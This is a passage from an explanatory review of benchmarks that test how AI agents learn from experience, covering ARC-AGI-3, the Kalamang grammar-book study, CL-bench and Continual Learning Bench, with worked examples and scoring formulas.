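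Low action counts could also come from skill that the model acquired in training. Suppose 1,024 equally likely rules could explain what a button does, and each well-chosen action rules out half of them. An agent that starts with all 1,024 rules needs ten actions to find the right one. An agent that has learned from training on similar puzzles that only eight of the rules ever occur in such games needs three. Both agents reason equally well from what they see, but the second did most of its learning during training.

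Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump in July, but The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. ARC Prize believes that models had previously trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

Astra's skill extends beyond coloured grids. Zeng and colleagues also ran it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where it won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness. This makes narrow preparation for ARC-AGI-3 a less likely explanation for its skill, though broad training on games with hidden rules could still account for both results.

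Computation between actions is the hardest of these explanations to exclude. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning or tool calls, so an agent can simulate a thousand moves before taking one, and only the move it takes counts. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that makes this simulation explicit. The agent writes a program that predicts the effect of every action, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to search for a plan. The harness then carries out the plan and stops at the first wrong prediction. On the public games, Schema raised the score of Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% in Claude Code to 99.2%, using 57% as many actions as the human total. ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress, because designers can adapt a harness to games they have seen, but the comparison does show how much simulation can reduce the number of actions the same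 model needs.

Some of that saving comes from better planning rather than learning. When Zeng and colleagues removed the planning tools and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts, its score fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. On the fifth level of ls20, the agent without planning tools started with a program that correctly predicted the results of all 252 moves it had made so far. It still took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full version, because it was bad at finding a short route.

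Removing other parts of Schema also lowered the score. An agent that described the rules in prose instead of code scored 58.8%. Without the check that stops a plan after a wrong prediction, the score fell to 52.4%, because the agent kept following plans that its observations had already refuted. This last loss is closer to a failure of learning, since the agent had the evidence but didn't use it.

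Astra's results by reasoning effort don't rule out hidden computation. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, 1.9 points below its score at maximum effort, but the cap on level scores could hide a large difference in the number of actions it took. An agent that takes half as many actions as the median human gets the same maximum score as one that takes 85% as many. ARC Prize reports the 51.7% saving only for maximum effort. Reporting the saving at the lowest setting too would show whether Astra needs more experience when it reasons less.

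ARC Prize says that the benchmark's scope and format are tightly limited, and that its games are deterministic, closed-ended and less complex than the real world. It doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of artificial general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says it is unclear how robust Astra's models of its surroundings are.

Determinism has a particularly large effect on how much experience an agent needs. In these games, an agent can learn what a button does from one click. If a new setting on a real server prevented crashes on 70% of days and the old one on 50%, an agent would need about 25 days of data before the difference reached two standard errors, however well it reasoned.

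## Testing mastery of unfamiliar material from documentation

A documentation test measures whether an agent can learn rules by reading them, rather than by acting as in ARC-AGI-3. New employees in many jobs learn this way, for example from the manual for the company's accounting software or the safety procedures for a machine. The experimenter gives the agent a document about something absent from its training, such as an invented programming language, and then assigns work that depends on the document. The agent's experience consists of reading the document, so the no-experience control is the same agent without it.

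A good score can reflect different achievements. Suppose a fictional country exempts goods under five kilograms from customs duty unless they contain glass. An agent that gives the weight limit when asked has quoted the document, which takes little more than a search. An agent that charges duty on a three-kilogram crate of light bulbs has applied the rule to a new case, because it had to recognize that the exception applied even though nobody mentioned glass. An agent that still charges the right duty hours later, when the rules have left its context window, is applying them fluently from what it retained.

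An agent with frozen weights has to keep what it learns from a document in a summary, notes or a script, such as one that calculates the duty owed. The grammar-book studies of 2023 and 2024 and CL-bench, a 2026 benchmark that uses newly written documents, leave the document in the context window, as EBR-bench does with its compressed rulebook. They can therefore test whether an agent can quote and apply the document, but not whether it can work fluently without it.

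### Translating a language from one grammar book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) used an early version of the design. Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a newly documented human language that the models had not seen in training, and had them translate to and from English. The 500-page book combines a linguist's explanations with more than 1,000 translated example sentences. The translations were scored with chrF, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

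This suggested that a model could learn a language by reading about it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) doubted this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the human could have learned from them while taking it. More importantly, nobody had separated the book's explanations from its examples. A model might do well by matching phrases against translated sentences, without understanding any grammar.

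Aycock and colleagues therefore split the book in two and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts. They combined the test sentences into one set of 100 and used chrF++, a version of the scale that also accounts for word order, so their scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Approximate length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
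| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| List of grammatical features, no Kalamang text | 10.8 | 13.9 | 68,400 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English, at less than a fifth of the length. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a grammatical label for each part of a word. They conclude that almost all of the benefit comes from the examples.

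The explanations added little when the model already had the examples, but they also helped on their own. In translation into Kalamang, they raised the score by 3.6 points when the model already had the examples and by 11.6 points when it had nothing else. The average of these two figures is 7.6 points. By this measure, the explanations account for about a third of the 23.4 points gained from the whole book. The same calculation for translation into English also gives about a third.

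However, the explanations may have helped mainly because they contain Kalamang words, rather than because they describe grammar. Across all the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The word list, which contains no grammar, produced higher scores than the explanations in both translation directions. The list of grammatical features was useless for translating into Kalamang, as expected, since it doesn't supply the words needed to translate. Adding that list to the examples is a better test of whether grammar helps, and it raised scores by only about half a point.

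Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model, NLLB, on the book's examples for about an hour on one GPU. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but its 28.6 into English was clearly worse than Gemini's score. A score of 34 into Kalamang is therefore not evidence that a model has understood an explanation.

Giving Gemini the whole book lowered its score for translating into Guarani, a language that was probably in its training data, from 26.6 to 22.2. With the examples alone, it scored 25.8. A long document can evidently interfere with a model's use of what it learned in training.

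The researchers did find some sign that the model could use grammar in tasks that depend on it more directly. The model did best with both the list of grammatical features and the examples when it had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones or label the parts of words, but the margins were slim. In the labelling test of 447 words, accuracy was 46.1% with the list and 45.4% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

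By the causal definition, Gemini learned from the book, since its score tripled. The dispute is about what it learned, and the evidence favours vocabulary and phrases over rules. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists the Kalamang benchmark among tests of how well models handle long inputs, alongside finding a fact buried in a long text. That classification fits the findings better than the benchmark's original title does. But Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model from 2024, and current models may learn much more from an explanation. Repeating the comparison with one of them would take few resources.

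### New knowledge in CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, applies the same idea to professional work. It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or sets of documents, and experts spent about 20 hours on each document or set and its tasks. Models receive an average of 10,400 tokens of text and a maximum of 65,000. About half of the tasks build on earlier ones about the same material.

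The experts obtained new knowledge in three ways. They invented some of it, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, such as a mathematical definition or a technical specification. They also used niche or very recent material, such as the manual for a newly released product. This last kind may not stay unfamiliar, because later models may be trained on it. An advantage of altered material is that a model relying on memory will get specific answers wrong.

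One task uses documentation for an invented programming interface that controls delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and refused, but the safe alternative it wrote left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, the mandatory call for legal clearance, and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. The model could look up whether a function existed but couldn't assemble a complete procedure from functions described in different places.

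The tasks fall into four groups: reasoning with specialist knowledge, applying a system of rules, carrying out a procedure, and working out patterns from data or a simulated environment. The last group was the hardest, and models solved an average of 11.8% of its tasks. In this group, the document often gives measurements without stating the law behind them, so the model has to infer the law before it can use it.

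Results on two sets of legal tasks also suggest that applying information is harder than looking it up. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, where the main job is to find an explicit provision and apply it. Models did much worse at legal advice, which requires them to weigh evidence and work out whose interests are at stake. The gap exceeded 25 points for Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max. The two sets also differ in their documents and grading criteria, so the type of reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

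### Strict grading and low scores

Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, or rubrics, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. In the first results, from February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The ten models averaged 17.2%. In a control without the documents, the success rate was under 1%.

These numbers look like almost total failure, but a typical task has about 17 rubrics. If a model meets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability

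$$p^{17}$$

so a model that meets 92% of the rubrics solves only 24% of the tasks. In practice, one misunderstanding can break several rubrics at once, so the true figure for GPT-5.1 may be different. Still, a score of 23.7% is compatible with answers that are mostly right.

The same arithmetic makes the control without the document less informative. A model that met 75% of the rubrics from general knowledge and common sense would solve only 0.8% of the tasks. The success rate of under 1% shows that models need the document to meet every rubric, but they might meet many of them without it. Comparing the share of rubrics met with and without the document would better measure how much models learn from it.

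Some rubrics also test very little learning. One requires the answer to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as stated in a source. A model can copy that figure from the source and may well have seen it in training.

GPT-5.1 judged the answers and also got the highest score. To check for favouritism, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max judge the answers too, and the verdicts of both matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time. Human annotators also found more than 90% of GPT-5.1's judgements accurate in a sample of 100 answers. These checks make strong favouritism unlikely, but they don't rule out a small bias, which could matter because GPT-5.1 led by only 2.6 points. Occasional errors by the judge also lower every score. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the rubrics that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a task with 17 rubrics fails 16% of the time.

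Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55% involved ignoring something in the document, 62% misusing something in it, and 35% breaking a formatting instruction. Many answers failed in more than one way. A model that has mastered an invented legal system still gets no credit if it puts its verdict under the wrong heading. The better models ignored the document less often, but all ten misused it about equally often.

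*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) helps to explain why. It traced 95.5% of the requirements it extracted to the task or the document, and 71.6% to explicit declarations. Twelve existing methods for helping models use a document brought only limited gains over putting the whole document in the prompt. Since most requirements are stated explicitly, models probably fail more often by overlooking or misapplying one than by missing a difficult inference.

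Scores also fell as inputs got longer. Opus 4.5's solve rate was over 20 percentage points lower on the tasks with the longest inputs than on those with the shortest. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle to learn from long documents. That is plausible, but the tasks with long documents may also be harder for other reasons. Padding a short document with irrelevant pages would isolate the effect of length.

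### Results since the first release

More recent scores date from July 2026, when Tencent released the official version of its model Hy3. According to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Tencent's own figures, Hy3 scored 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8%. Hy3's score was 6.6 points higher than the 17.2% of Tencent's earlier model, HY 2.0, on a benchmark Tencent helped to build. Opus improved by less than four points between versions 4.5 and 4.8.

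Strict grading should magnify improvement. In the simple model above, raising the share of rubrics met from 92% to 93% raises the share of tasks solved from 24% to 29%. Opus's small rise therefore suggests that it got only slightly better at these tasks, unless flawed rubrics or judge errors were already limiting its score.

These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than the models of early July. CL-bench scores from that month are therefore a poor guide to how well the best models now learn from documents.

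Two related benchmarks use different kinds of material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) replaces professional documents with everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. Epoch AI's profile *CL-bench Life* lists 405 tasks with 5,348 rubrics. Hy3 scored 17.0%. Most of the material fits easily in a current model's context window, and a model's skill with long texts is only weakly related to its score. The difficulty seems to be piecing together a coherent picture from fragments. *CLBench-V* extends the approach to figures, maps and web pages, and organises its tasks to help identify where a model's use of the material fails.

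### Controls for documentation tests

At a minimum, the test needs a run without the document to measure what the agent already knows or can guess. That run needs partial-credit scoring, as CL-bench illustrates.

Changing facts in the document tests whether the agent relies on it. The experimenter gives the original document to one copy of the agent and a version with a few altered rules to another, then compares their answers to questions whose correct answers differ between the two versions. If both copies give the same answers, they are drawing on something other than the document. CL-bench includes altered documents, but comparing two versions of the same document is more informative because the questions stay the same.

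Removing either the examples or the explanations shows which of them the agent uses. The experimenter should test the agent with both, with each alone, and with neither, since each part can raise the score a lot alone but little when the other is present, as the Kalamang results illustrate. Removing text also shortens the prompt, which may make the remaining text easier to use. Aycock and colleagues found no significant relation between length and score, but they compared only three versions of the book in each translation direction, far too few to detect one. Replacing the missing part with irrelevant text of the same length would control for this effect.

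Taking the document away after a period of study tests what the agent has retained. This is useful when the agent keeps the notes, summaries and code it wrote, but not the document or any copy of it. If the experimenter deletes those too, an agent with frozen weights retains nothing, and the test only measures its score without the document. *From Context to Skills* (2026) has models convert CL-bench documents into written skills and compares scores with and without those skills. Withholding the documents during the tasks would make this a test of retention.

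Current agents would probably lose a good deal of a manual's content when summarising it. In *CompAct-Bench*, Pan (2026) took successful agent runs, had various models summarise the work up to some point, and let the same agent continue from each summary. Even with summaries by the strongest models, success rates fell substantially when the summaries had to be very short. Some summaries left out results, and others distorted them, for example by presenting an open question as settled. Pan tested summaries of the agent's own work, but the same errors could easily occur in summaries of a manual. A summary might keep a rule but drop its exception, and the agent would then confidently apply the rule where it doesn't hold.

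### A worked example with an invented interface

A hypothetical data-storage library called Tallow exists only in a 40-page manual and a working simulator. A program writes records one at a time, but they become permanent only when it calls `seal()`. One seal can cover at most 64 records. If a seal fails, Tallow discards everything written since the last successful one.

A factual question might be how many records one seal can cover. An application task might be to write a program that copies 500 records and recovers from any failure, which the manual never discusses. A correct program makes eight seals if none fails. If the fifth fails, the program has to resume at record 257, because only the first four batches of 64 are safe. Resuming at record 321, where it stopped writing, would silently lose 64 records.

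The altered manual reduces the limit to 48 records, and the simulator changes to match. The program now needs 11 seals, and if the fifth fails, it has to resume at record 193. An agent that has read only this version has no reason to use batches of 64, so if it does, the original manual was probably in its training data.

After an hour of study and practice, the experimenter removes the manual, clears the context window and lets the agent keep two pages of its own notes. The table shows hypothetical scores out of 100 for four agents. The scores in every column except the second are for programs that none of the agents has written before.

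| What the agent relies on | No manual | Factual questions, manual open | Manual open | Altered manual | Manual removed, notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | 75 | 92 | 77 | 15 | 75 |
| Lookup | 4 | 98 | 22 | 21 | 6 |
| Application with the manual open | 4 | 98 | 80 | 79 | 18 |
| Mastery | 4 | 98 | 80 | 79 | 74 |

All four agents do well on factual questions, so a test of only those would barely distinguish them. The agent that relies on recall is identifiable because it scores 75 without the manual and its score drops sharply when the rules change. The agent that relies on lookup can find any sentence in the manual but rarely uses what it finds to write a working program. The last two agents perform alike until the manual is removed.

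An agent may score low with the manual open because it is a weak programmer, not because it can only look things up. The experimenter can check by setting equally difficult tasks in a database that the agent knows well. If it scores 85 there and 22 with Tallow, it has trouble applying the manual, whereas a score of 25 on both points to weak programming.

The score of 74 in the last row also needs checking, because the agent practised on the simulator as well as reading the manual. It could have learned about the limit of 64 from the simulator's error messages alone. Another copy of the agent should therefore get the same hour with the simulator but no manual. If that copy scores 70, the agent learned most of what it knows from practice.

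A score of 74 doesn't by itself show fluency either. An agent that reopens its notes before every line is still looking things up. The experimenter can count how often it does so and how many programs fail before one works. If the agent opens its notes 12 times while writing the first program and once while writing the tenth, it has become more fluent, unless it is just reusing a saved copying function. A task that this function can't solve, such as merging two stores whose seals fail at different moments, would test whether the agent can work with Tallow's rules.

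## Following agents through streams of related tasks

Employees learn things on the job that no manual contains, such as that one department records prices in cents or that a certain client always disputes the first invoice. To test whether an agent can learn this way, experimenters give it a stream, which is a sequence of related tasks that share some hidden structure. In some streams the environment also changes partway through, so that part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

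### Transfer and forgetting in a table of scores

A stream of tasks can show whether work on one task helps with the next, and whether the agent can still do earlier tasks. To measure both, the experimenter saves the agent's accumulated state after each task and tests a copy on every task in the stream. Testing the agent itself would give it extra experience. Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's orders, then about its refunds, and then about its stock. The table gives hypothetical scores out of 100.

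| State of the agent | Orders | Refunds | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| After orders | 80 | 55 | 35 |
| After refunds | 70 | 85 | 50 |
| After stock | 60 | 80 | 75 |

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after the agent has worked through $i$ of the $T$ tasks, so that $R_{0,j}$ is the score of a fresh agent. Forward transfer is the benefit of earlier tasks to a task that the agent hasn't started yet:

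$$\text{FT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}\right)$$

Working on orders raised the refunds score from 40 to 55, and working on orders and refunds raised the stock score from 30 to 50. Forward transfer is the average of these two increases, 17.5 points. In Continual Learning Bench, the gain on a single instance is the same kind of increase, before averaging.

Forgetting is the drop from the agent's best earlier score on a task to its score at the end of the stream:

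$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le i < T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

The agent's score on orders fell from 80 to 60 and its score on refunds fell from 85 to 80, an average drop of 12.5 points. Some researchers instead report backward transfer, which is the agent's final score on a task minus its score just after working on that task, and which averages −12.5 points here.

Plasticity is the ability to take in new information, and stability is the ability to keep what is still useful. Researchers calculate them in several ways. One simple pair is the average improvement from working on a task, and the average share of that task's score that survives to the end:

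$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(R_{j,j} - R_{j-1,j}\right), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\frac{R_{T,j}}{R_{j,j}}$$

The agent improved by 40, 30 and 25 points, so its plasticity, the average gain, is 31.7. It kept 75% of its score on orders and 94% on refunds, so its stability, the average share kept, is 0.85. The two figures should be reported together because an agent that never learns anything has perfect stability.

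If the agent's weights are frozen, it can't forget the way a retrained model does. Its scores on old tasks can still fall because it overwrote its notes, compaction dropped a detail, or newer notes mislead it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) demonstrates the last problem with a 12-round stream of code repairs. The experimenters changed only which tasks could retrieve the stored skills, and this determined whether a skill useful for one family of tasks raised or lowered overall performance.

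Forgetting also isn't always a fault. If the company replaces its order system after the second task, a lower score on questions about the old one doesn't matter.

### Why chaining ordinary benchmark problems fails

The easiest way to build a stream would be to take an existing benchmark and stop resetting the agent between problems, but benchmark designers usually want independent problems, like the AIME questions. On independent problems, a perfect learner scores the same as an agent without memory. A stronger model still scores higher, which is easy to mistake for better learning. Any gain across the stream may come from something trivial, such as finding out which answer format the grader accepts.

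*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with coding, research and language tasks. Its compositional streams are designed so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, which its naive streams don't guarantee. The compositional streams showed differences in plasticity between memory designs more clearly than the naive streams did. Gains from memory were often small in naive streams and on held-out tasks, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. No improvement on a chained benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't learn.

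Knowing how the tasks relate also lets an experimenter test where a gain comes from. If the seventh task can reuse a parser from the second, the experimenter can drop the second task and see whether the gain on the seventh disappears. But a stream built for reuse probably contains more reusable material than ordinary work does, so its gains may be larger than an employer would see. *Continual Learning Exam* is designed to stay closer to real jobs. Its 120 sequences of five assignments cover 89 professional roles, and five forms of transferable knowledge connect the assignments.

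### The six domains of Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues hide the shared structure and leave the agent to find it. They admit a sequence to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three criteria:

- **Headroom:** a fresh agent scores well below the maximum, because the structure is specific to the environment and general training doesn't reveal it.
- **Shared latent structure:** the instances have something in common that an agent can discover and exploit.
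- **A learning mechanism:** earlier instances provide useful information for later ones, for example through error messages or failed tests.

Two or three specialists then reviewed each sequence for realism, reusable knowledge and measurable improvement. The benchmark has 301 instances in total.

| Domain | Instances | What the agent can discover | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Every transmitter on the band, including silent ones | A more accurate map of occupied frequencies |
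| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug reports | The layout and test commands of two repositories | A working fix in fewer steps |
| Cohort studies | 20 datasets | What predicts survival from a fictional disease | Better survival estimates than the study's average |
| Database exploration | 40 questions | The quirks of an unfamiliar database | A right answer after fewer queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
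| Sales prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows by product and city | Smaller forecast errors |

Some domains meet the criteria better than others. The bug reports come from an existing benchmark, SWE-bench. They share structure because each block comes from one repository, but both repositories are public, so a model may know them from training. In the cohort studies, the agent never learns its score and can only check whether the studies agree with one another, which gives it rather little to learn from. Poker strongly rewards existing ability. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the unit of the stakes) over 120 hands, while GPT-5.4 won about 134.

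Spectrum monitoring is the cleanest test of memory. Without history, all twelve systems scored a total of 19.8 out of 90, because no model can report a transmitter that is silent in the only scan it sees. Doing better requires little more than keeping an accurate list of transmitters.

### A database that changes halfway

The database holds Amazon product data and reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments. Asawa and colleagues shortened the column names, so that price became `prc`, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two groups. They also added decoys, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of categories.

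The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it uses $q$ queries and answers correctly, it scores

$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer scores zero. Suppose the eighth question asks how many electronics reviews come from verified purchases. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. A fresh copy that needs three queries scores 0.80, so the gain is 0.13. Experience is worth much more when it prevents a mistake. A fresh copy that reads cents as dollars gets a zero however few queries it uses. With Sonnet 4.6, keeping the full history raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.38, and the fresh copies often scored zero.

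After question 20, a database migration adds a column of updated prices for electronics but keeps the old price column. For musical instruments, it adds separate columns for the year and month of a review and removes 30% of the original timestamps. These changes are hard to notice because the old queries still run. For example, a query on the old price column returns a plausible but wrong number.

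Asawa and colleagues tell the agent that a migration has taken place and tell it when its answers are wrong. The agent still has to work out which of its beliefs are true, but it doesn't have to detect the change unaided. They found that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs despite this feedback.

Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) saw similar trouble in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, where they treated each new level of a game as a new task. Over seven runs, agents rarely reused scripts from earlier levels (33 of 630 script references) and never revised their notes. The most damaging error was carrying over a fixed value that no longer held, such as a coordinate from the previous level. One agent solved this by rewriting the script so that the agent had to supply the value each time.

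### Normalised gain and weak baselines

The six domains use different units, so averaging their raw gains would make no sense. Asawa and colleagues therefore average the normalised gain, which is the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible. It can also be written in terms of what the experienced agent (sf) still gets wrong, compared with the fresh copy (sl):

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}} = 1 - \frac{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sf}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}$$

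A normalised gain of 1 means that experience closed the whole gap to the maximum, and a negative value means that experience did harm.

The second form shows why a weak baseline raises the normalised gain. Suppose two agents both score 0.6 out of 1 with experience. If the first scores 0.4 without experience, its normalised gain is $0.2/0.6$, or 0.33. If the second scores 0.2, its gain is $0.4/0.8$, or 0.5. The second agent may have learned more, or its baseline may be low because its harness works badly when its memory is empty, in which case the larger gain is an artefact. A developer could also raise the gain by making the reset version worse.

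In the cohort studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad that it rewrites at each turn had the largest raw gain of the twelve systems but also the lowest score. Its total was −0.78 with experience and −1.58 without. The same model with its full history gained less but scored higher, at 0.76 with experience and 0.58 without.

The published error bars for gain also leave out chance variation in the baseline, because Asawa and colleagues ran most experienced systems five times but each fresh baseline only once. On the bug reports, five systems that all used GPT-5.4 had baselines between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19. That spread is as large as many of the gains, though some of it comes from differences between the harnesses.

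### Results from June 2026 and the current leaderboard

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window was both the best and the simplest system in the June paper, with a normalised gain of 25.4%. The table breaks this down by domain, using the published totals.

| Domain | Average without history | Average with history | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales prediction | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 70.9% |
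| Database exploration | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25.3% |
| Spectrum monitoring | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24.0% |
| Codebase adaptation | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 22.6% |
| Cohort studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 6.9% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 2.8% |

Sales prediction accounts for almost half of the overall figure, although it has only 12 of the 301 instances. Without it, the average would be 16.3%. In this domain, the agent sees one store's sales for one year at a time, and the company then discards the data. An agent that has saved its files can fit a model to several years and stores, while a fresh copy has only one of each. This is a benefit of experience, but much of it may come from having more data.

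As Asawa and colleagues say, systems gained little from experience in the cohort studies, where seven of the twelve did worse with it, and in poker, where five did. They say the same of the bug reports, but the results there are less clear. Four systems did worse, while the top system gained about as much as it did in spectrum monitoring.

The paper's best-known conclusion is that full history beat dedicated memory systems. The next table compares full history with several alternatives, including Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE, which updates a playbook after each instance. The reward column shows performance relative to GPT-5.4 without history, which is set to zero.

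| System | Model | Reward, June | Gain, June | Gain, current leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
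| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

With GPT-5.4, full history clearly beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much and gained less than half as much. Full history didn't beat Mem0 on gain, even in June, and its lead in reward was well within the margin of error. It is safer to conclude that elaborate memory systems offered no consistent advantage over keeping everything. Raw histories also did well in Learn2Play Bench. The streams are fairly short, though, and an agent that can fit most of its history in the context window has little need for a system that selects from it.

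Memory sometimes made performance much worse. In poker, the notepad cut Sonnet 4.6's winnings from 317 big blinds to 115. Asawa tentatively suggests that such failures happen because a model becomes confident in what it has written down and has more trouble revising it.

*SCLATE* (2026) reports more encouraging results for memory. It ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays, and every memory configuration beat the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The two results are compatible, since some memory can be much better than none even if a second system adds little.

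Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still lists the same twelve systems, with no model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Its averages differ from the paper's, although the raw totals for spectrum monitoring are identical. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 doubled from 7.8% in the paper to 15.6% on the leaderboard, so small differences in the ranking aren't reliable.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* covers somewhat newer models. In its main comparison, five agents usually had 30 minutes for each task. After a quarter of the time, the agents that kept their state led their reset copies by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the average lead had fallen to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

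The study also averages the best score so far over the whole time limit, which rewards finding good solutions early. On this measure, experience added 21.3 points for Kimi K3 and 20.9 for Sonnet 4.6. The other three agents benefited much less: Opus 5 gained 7.5 points, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1 and GPT-5.4 gained just 3.0. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 also submitted their first valid solution about nine minutes sooner than their reset copies. The score counts as zero until the first submission, so submitting a 70-point solution nine minutes earlier adds 21 points on its own. Knowing how to produce a valid submission may therefore explain much of the two largest gains. Most comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

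### How Continual Learning Bench splits stability from plasticity

Asawa and colleagues also divide the normalised gain into two parts. They call each stretch of a stream with constant properties a variant, such as the hands against one type of opponent. The stability part comes from the first instance of each variant, when the agent has only older experience to rely on. The plasticity part comes from all the other instances:

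$$\hat{g} = \underbrace{f_B\,\frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}}_B - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}_B}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{f_W\,\frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}}_W - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}_W}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

Here $B$ marks the first instances, $W$ marks the rest, and $f_B$ and $f_W$ are their shares of the stream.

On this measure, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability. Asawa and colleagues take this as a sign that these systems lose information when the variant changes.

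The formula makes that conclusion less certain because it counts the benefit of an old lesson as stability only on the first instance of each variant. If an agent learns at question 5 of the database stream that electronics prices are in cents and uses this at question 30, the benefit counts as plasticity. If the two halves of the stream are its variants, the first instances are questions 1 and 21. The agent has no experience at question 1, so only question 21 can count toward stability. An agent that forgot nothing and gained equally on questions 2 to 40 would therefore get under 3% of its gain from stability. In sales prediction, every fourth instance starts a new variant, so that domain has much more influence on the result.

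Poker tests retention more directly because two of the opponents return. An opponent that calls every bet plays hands 1–20 and 51–60, and an aggressive one plays hands 21–50 and 96–120. Comparing the start of the second meeting with the start of the first, after subtracting the fresh copy's scores, would show what the agent remembered. But most systems gained so little at poker that they had hardly any improvement to lose.

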